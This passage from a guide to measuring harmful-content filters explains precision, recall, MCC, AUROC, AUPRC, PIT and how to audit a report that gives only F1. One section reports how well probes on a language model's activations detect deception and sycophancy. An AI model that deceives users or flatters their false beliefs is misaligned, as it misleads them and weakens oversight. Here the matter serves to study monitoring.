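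PRISM accepts fewer wrong steps on PRMBench and also picks better answers, improving accuracy by up to 33%. This suggests that PRMBench measures something useful, although the training changed several things at once and any of them could have helped. A developer who needs a model to pick answers should still test it on that task. If the goal is to find faulty reasoning behind right answers, the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps accepted are more informative than PRMScore.

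## What to report, and how to check someone else's report

The table below lists the main measures that can accompany or replace F1 in an evaluation of filter A. Filter A's results are for a threshold of 0.5, except for recall at a fixed false positive rate and the last three rows. The last three rows are estimates that assume scores are spread evenly between the operating points already given.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Filter A |
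|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | TP/(TP+FP) and TP/(TP+FN) | What share of flags is right, and what share of harmful messages does the filter catch? | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| F* | TP/(TP+FP+FN) | Of the messages that are harmful, flagged or both, what share is both? | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (TP×TN − FP×FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | How closely do the flags follow the labels? | 0.78 |
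| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | Highest recall with FP/(FP+TN) within the limit | How much does the filter catch if it may block only 1% of harmless messages? | At least 0.60 |
| Expected cost | (r×FN + FP)/all cases | How much harm do the errors do per message, if a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm? | 0.12 for r = 5 |
| AUROC | Share of harmful–harmless pairs with the harmful message on top | Does a harmful message usually score above a harmless one? | About 0.94 |
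| AUPRC | Sum of precision × gain in recall, going down the ranking | How high is precision, on average, as recall rises? | About 0.82 |
| Precision at the indistinguishability threshold (PIT) | Precision where flagged messages and harmful ones score equally high | What share of flags is right at that threshold? | About 0.71 |

### Measures at one threshold

Precision and recall are the easiest metrics to explain to the people who will use the filter. Together with prevalence, they also determine every proportion in the confusion matrix. Either one alone is easy to inflate, because flagging everything gives perfect recall and flagging only the most obvious message usually gives perfect precision. Even together, they often don't settle which of two filters is better, since one may have higher precision and the other higher recall.

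F* equals F1/(2 − F1) and always ranks filters in the same order as F1. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) lists other names for it, including the Jaccard coefficient, the threat score and the critical success index. Reinke and colleagues describe a 2018 competition on outlining cells in images whose organisers wrongly called this formula "precision", and influential later papers copied the term.

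MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. Unlike F1, it stays the same if the company makes "harmless" the positive class. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a classifier has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.90. With no true negatives, its MCC is −0.10 because it got every negative case wrong. With 100 true negatives, its MCC is 0.81, and beyond 1,000 it stays close to 0.89. MCC therefore adds little to F1 when negatives are plentiful. It also doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. Filter A scores 0.73 at a threshold of 0.3, where it misses 100 harmful messages, and 0.72 at a threshold of 0.8, where it misses 400.

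Expected cost is the only measure in the table that lets the company state how bad each error is. *Performance metrics in machine learning* compares five ways of choosing a threshold, on artificial data where a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold tuned for F1 had the highest F1 on the test set, 0.74, and the highest cost, 474 per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of positives had an F1 of 0.52 and a cost of 274.

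The cost ratio is the weak point, because the calculated cost is arbitrary if the ratio is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get a ratio from the people who make the decision. Its example, ADNEX, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations per necessary one. An evaluator can calculate the cost across such a range and check whether the same model is better throughout.

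Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for two properties. A model should not, on average, score better by giving wrong probabilities, and the measure should either describe statistical quality alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that had neither property. It lacks the first because of the half-of-F1 rule. A calibrated filter with a best F1 of 0.50 reaches it at a threshold of 0.25, so doubling all its scores would raise its F1 at the default threshold of 0.5, even though the new scores would be wrong.

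Recall at a fixed false positive rate suits people who know how many false alarms they will tolerate. It needs plenty of negative cases. With 50 harmless messages, one false alarm is a rate of 2%, so measuring a rate of 1% takes at least 100. Even with 100, a single false alarm is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.4%.

### Measures that average over thresholds

AUROC is also the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. For filter A, about 96% of that area comes from thresholds at which the filter would block more than 5.6% of harmless messages, and the company would probably never use those thresholds. Hand and colleagues leave such measures out of their comparison for this reason. They accept these measures when someone has to choose a classifier before knowing the threshold, but warn that the ranking may not hold once someone settles on a threshold.

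*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate for the same detectors. The detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, trained to detect deception by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On two collections of dialogues unlike the training data, one probe had an AUROC of 0.696. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 3.3% of the deceptive responses, or about 13 of 398, compared with 1% for random scores. The probe with the best AUROC, 0.722, caught 7.5%.

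A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch more cases at a strict threshold. A probe for sycophancy, agreeing with a user's false belief, had an AUROC of 0.802 on unfamiliar maths questions but caught only 1.8% of cases at a 1% false positive rate. Two probes for high-stakes conversations had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968 on familiar data, but at the same false positive rate one caught 39.8% of cases and the other 68.4%.

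Bajwa and Poesio chose AUROC as their main measure because no threshold was comparable across their probe types or between familiar and unfamiliar data. That is a fair reason in a study of how to build probes. Someone who wants to run a probe on live traffic needs the recall figures, which they also report for test sets with at least 100 negative cases. One deception set has only 27 honest responses, so its smallest possible false positive rate above zero is 3.7%.

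### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule. They rewrite both measures as averages over thresholds t, with one threshold at the score of each positive case:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

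AUPRC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases flagged at t]

FPR is the false positive rate and b is prevalence. The only difference between the two metrics that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides FPR by the share of cases flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down, while both lower AUROC by the same amount.

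Suppose a filter ranks ten messages, and the three harmful ones come second, third and seventh. The filter makes two mistakes that swapping neighbours would fix, because the harmless messages in first and sixth place are each just above a harmful one.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| After swapping first and second | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| After swapping sixth and seventh | 0.76 | 0.56 |

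Both repairs raise AUROC equally, but the one at the top of the list raises AUPRC seven times as much. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, regardless of prevalence. They recommend AUROC when misses are harmful, as in cancer screening, because the mistakes to fix are positive cases with low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are costly and only the top of the list is used, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive tests.

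They also found a fairness problem with AUPRC. Suppose 5% of English messages and 1% of Spanish ones are harmful. Most high-scoring messages will be English, so a developer who selects models by AUPRC will tend to favour improvements in English. In simulations with these two prevalences, selecting by AUPRC helped the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version it also worsened the ranking within the other group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

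McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Van Calster and colleagues also see "no grounds" for calling AUROC misleading, since it measures only how well the scores separate the two groups. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and changes with prevalence. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, AUROC stayed at 0.866 when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, while average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is still about 32 times a random ranking's score, so a report should give that score beside average precision.

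*VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim, on the grounds that the many normal cases can dominate AUROC. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in a network, found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked methods differently on imbalanced data. It prefers AUPRC, but the disagreement doesn't show which measure is right.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) has a stronger argument. Its intended users need to limit the share of their flags that are wrong, and a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that when positives are rare. This fits McDermott and colleagues' exception for harmful false positives. But the paper also rejects AUPRC, because AUPRC is based on the best precision at each level of recall, and these users want the best recall at a set level of precision.

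Another weakness of AUROC is that adding easy negatives raises it. This is easy to confuse with an effect of low prevalence, but adding negatives of the same difficulty as the existing ones leaves AUROC unchanged. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2026) kept 1,000 difficult negatives and increased the number of easy ones from 100 to 10,000. AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.96, although the model was no better at the difficult cases.

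If the company already knows roughly what threshold it will use, it can avoid the dispute by reporting precision and recall at that threshold. The two areas are more useful to a developer comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them.

### Precision at the indistinguishability threshold

Sumpter proposes PIT as a replacement for F1 that people can put into words. Take one random message that is really harmful and one random message that the filter flagged. The chance that the really harmful one has the higher score is

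B = recall × (precision/2 + α × (1 − precision))

where α is the chance that a true positive outscores a false positive. As the threshold falls, the filter flags weaker cases and B rises. PIT is the precision at the threshold where B reaches one half, so that the flagged messages score neither higher nor lower than the harmful ones overall.

For filter A, B is about 0.44 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 0.56 at a threshold of 0.3. B reaches 0.5 between those two thresholds, where the filter flags about 850 harmful and 350 harmless messages. PIT is therefore about 0.71, with a recall of 0.85.

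Sumpter tested two classifiers on a public set of mammograms. Both had an AUROC of 0.92, but their PITs were 0.35 and 0.49. Easy negatives don't inflate PIT, which is an advantage over AUROC. PIT's advantage over F1 is smaller, since the classifiers' highest F1 scores, 0.60 and 0.69, put them in the same order.

PIT can mislead if readers take it for the precision they will get in use. Its threshold comes from the ranking of the scores and doesn't account for the harm each error does. At that threshold, a classifier always flags more cases than there are positives. One of the mammogram classifiers flagged 260 regions when only 130 were positive. PIT also depends on prevalence, like any precision.

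### Matching the measure to the use

Hand and colleagues' main principle is that the measure should match the classifier's purpose. When they ranked four classifiers by ten measures on two datasets, the order changed radically with the measure. They ask researchers to state their aim, decide whether all four cells of the confusion matrix matter and whether one type of error is worse than the other, and explain how the chosen measure fits. Reinke and colleagues found that the organisers of 24% of 138 image-analysis competitions had instead chosen their measures because they were common practice.

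Suppose the company could use filter A either to delete messages automatically or to fill a queue for human reviewers. On a live service where 1% of messages are harmful, 100,000 messages would give:

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Extra messages flagged per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 550 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 800 | 2,200 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 5,500 | 34 |

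With automatic deletion, every false alarm removes a harmless message and nobody checks the decision, so the main measures should be recall at a low false positive rate and precision at the live prevalence. Only the 0.8 threshold meets a 1% limit on the false positive rate, and 550 of its 1,150 deletions would still be wrong. For nine deletions in ten to be right at this prevalence, recall would have to be 891 times the false positive rate, but at 0.8 it is only 108 times. Filter A isn't ready for automatic deletion at any of the three thresholds.

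In a review queue, a false alarm takes only a minute or so of a reviewer's time, so the useful measures are the number of harmful messages found within the reviewers' capacity and the number of extra messages they must read to find one more. A company willing to have reviewers read 20 more messages for each additional harmful one would choose a threshold of 0.5. F1 is highest at 0.8 at this prevalence, but with that threshold the queue would contain only 14% of the self-harm messages, so the company should check recall for each kind of harm before choosing a capacity.

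### A model report for filter A

A useful report fits on a page. This one gives 95% intervals in brackets:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages, labelled by human readers |
| Positive class | "Harmful", prevalence 10% |
| Threshold | 0.5, which had the highest F1 of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on separate validation messages; fixed before the test |
| Counts | 800 TP, 200 FP, 200 FN, 8,800 TN |
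| Recall | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.82) |
| Precision | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.82) |
| False positive rate | 2.2% (1.9% to 2.5%) |
| F1 | 0.80 |
| Expected in use, at 1% prevalence | Precision 0.27, F1 0.40 |
| At a threshold of 0.3 | Recall 0.90, false positive rate 5.6% |
| At a threshold of 0.8 | Recall 0.60, false positive rate 0.6% |

The breakdown by kind of message belongs directly below it:

| Kind of message | Flagged | Share flagged |
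|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 540 of 600 | 90% (87% to 92%) |
| Fraud | 200 of 250 | 80% (75% to 84%) |
| Encouraging self-harm | 40 of 100 | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| Weapons instructions | 20 of 50 | 40% (28% to 54%) |
| Harmless, about the sender's own distress | 60 of 300 | 20% (16% to 25%) |
| Harmless, everything else | 140 of 8,700 | 1.6% (1.4% to 1.9%) |

A full report would add how well the readers agreed on the labels, the causes they assigned to the 400 errors, and how many versions of the filter the company tried. The most useful addition is a file with the score, label and kind of every test message, without the text if privacy requires it. Anyone could then calculate the results at another threshold.

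### Auditing a report that gives only F1

Suppose a competing vendor advertises filter D with an F1 of 0.85, higher than filter A's 0.80. The company asks about the test set and learns that it had 3,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless messages.

A filter that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.75 on that test set, so filter D's lead over it is modest. In general, flagging everything does at least as well as a reported F1 whenever prevalence is at or above F*, which equals F1/(2 − F1). For filter D, F* is 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74.

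F* is also the lowest value that either precision or recall can have. Filter D must therefore have caught at least 2,217 of the 3,000 harmful messages. The rule from earlier for classifiers with equal F1 gives the false positives:

FP = (2/0.85 − 1) × TP − 3,000

D produced 0 false positives if it caught 2,217 of the harmful messages, and 1,059 if it caught all of them. On the evidence so far, its false positive rate could be from 0% to 53%.

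One more figure settles the matter. If the vendor also gives a precision of 0.80, recall is

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.68/0.75 = 0.91

The filter then had about 2,720 true positives and 680 false positives, so it flagged 34% of the harmless messages. Its F1 would be about 0.37 at the 10% prevalence of filter A's test. Rounding in the published figures hardly changes this, since the false positive rate would still be between about 32% and 36%.

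Accuracy can take the place of precision. If E is the total number of errors, which is (1 − accuracy) × the number of cases, then

TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

For filter A, an accuracy of 96% means 400 errors, and the formula gives 0.80 × 400/0.40, or 800. Sometimes the threshold rule alone is enough. *VAE-Inf* flags a share of cases equal to the known share of positives, for example the top 0.17% of card transactions. False positives and false negatives are then equal in number, so precision, recall and F1 are equal too.

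If a report gives accuracy, recall and specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) but not prevalence, the prevalence is (accuracy − specificity)/(recall − specificity). *Performance metrics in machine learning* shows how much rounding affects this calculation. An accuracy of 0.83 with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 implies a prevalence between 13% and 27%. With an accuracy of 0.90, a recall of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90, any prevalence is possible.

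The reported scores should also be consistent with each other. Accuracy has to lie between recall and specificity, and F1 between precision and recall. An F1 outside that range often means that the researchers averaged over classes or folds. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) sets out a stricter test of whether the described experiment could have produced the reported scores. *mlscorecheck* (2023) presents software for it. For a single test set, the software searches all possible confusion matrices for one that matches all the scores after rounding.

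Checking whether reported scores are consistent with each other can catch errors that look harmless. If a test set has 50 positive and 150 negative cases, a recall of 0.8400 and a specificity of 0.9400 imply an accuracy of 0.9150, so a reported 0.9133 is impossible. But a failed check doesn't prove that the experiment contains a mistake. *Performance metrics in machine learning* describes correct fold averages that failed the check when the software treated them as results from one pooled test set.

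The remaining questions have to go to whoever wrote the report:

1. **Which class is positive, and how many cases of each class were there?** Without this, nobody can compare the score with flagging everything.
2. **What was the threshold, and which data did you use to choose it?** If the answer is the test set, the score is a best F1.
3. **Which formula produced the F1?** Software settings matter as well as the type of average. In one example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, the same predictions had a macro F1 of 0.667 or 0.444, depending on whether the software counted a class that never occurred.
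4. **What do you mean by "false positive rate"?** Hand and colleagues list it as another name for the share of flags that are wrong, which for filter A is 20% instead of 2.2%.
5. **What is the recall for each kind of case, and how many cases does it come from?** A recall of 0.80 from ten messages says very little.
6. **Which harmless cases does the filter flag?** The answer shows whose messages it will block.
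7. **How many models, settings and runs did you try before this one?** The best of many is partly luck.
8. **What prevalence do you expect in use?** With recall and the false positive rate, this is enough to recalculate precision and F1.
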